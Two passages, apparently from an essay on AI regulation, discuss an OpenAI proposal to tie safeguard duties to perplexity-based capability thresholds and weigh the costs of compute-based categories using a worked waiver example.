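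OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a shared capability threshold. The thresholds would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. They would therefore cover models that became more capable through efficient training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could make a model more dangerous without changing its score. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's own code.

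So people who rely on expected harm can endorse a category, but they should compare it with the alternatives as they would any other policy, counting its errors, the cost of applying it and the ways to evade it. They may then have to enforce it even where it gives the wrong result. Suppose an official is certain that one model above the compute line is safe. Waiving its duties would save $3 million. If the waiver also made the developer of a dangerous model 20 percentage points more likely to escape duties worth $20 million, the expected loss would be $4 million, and the official should refuse. If the official could grant the waiver through a review that dangerous models would fail, the same calculation would favour granting it.
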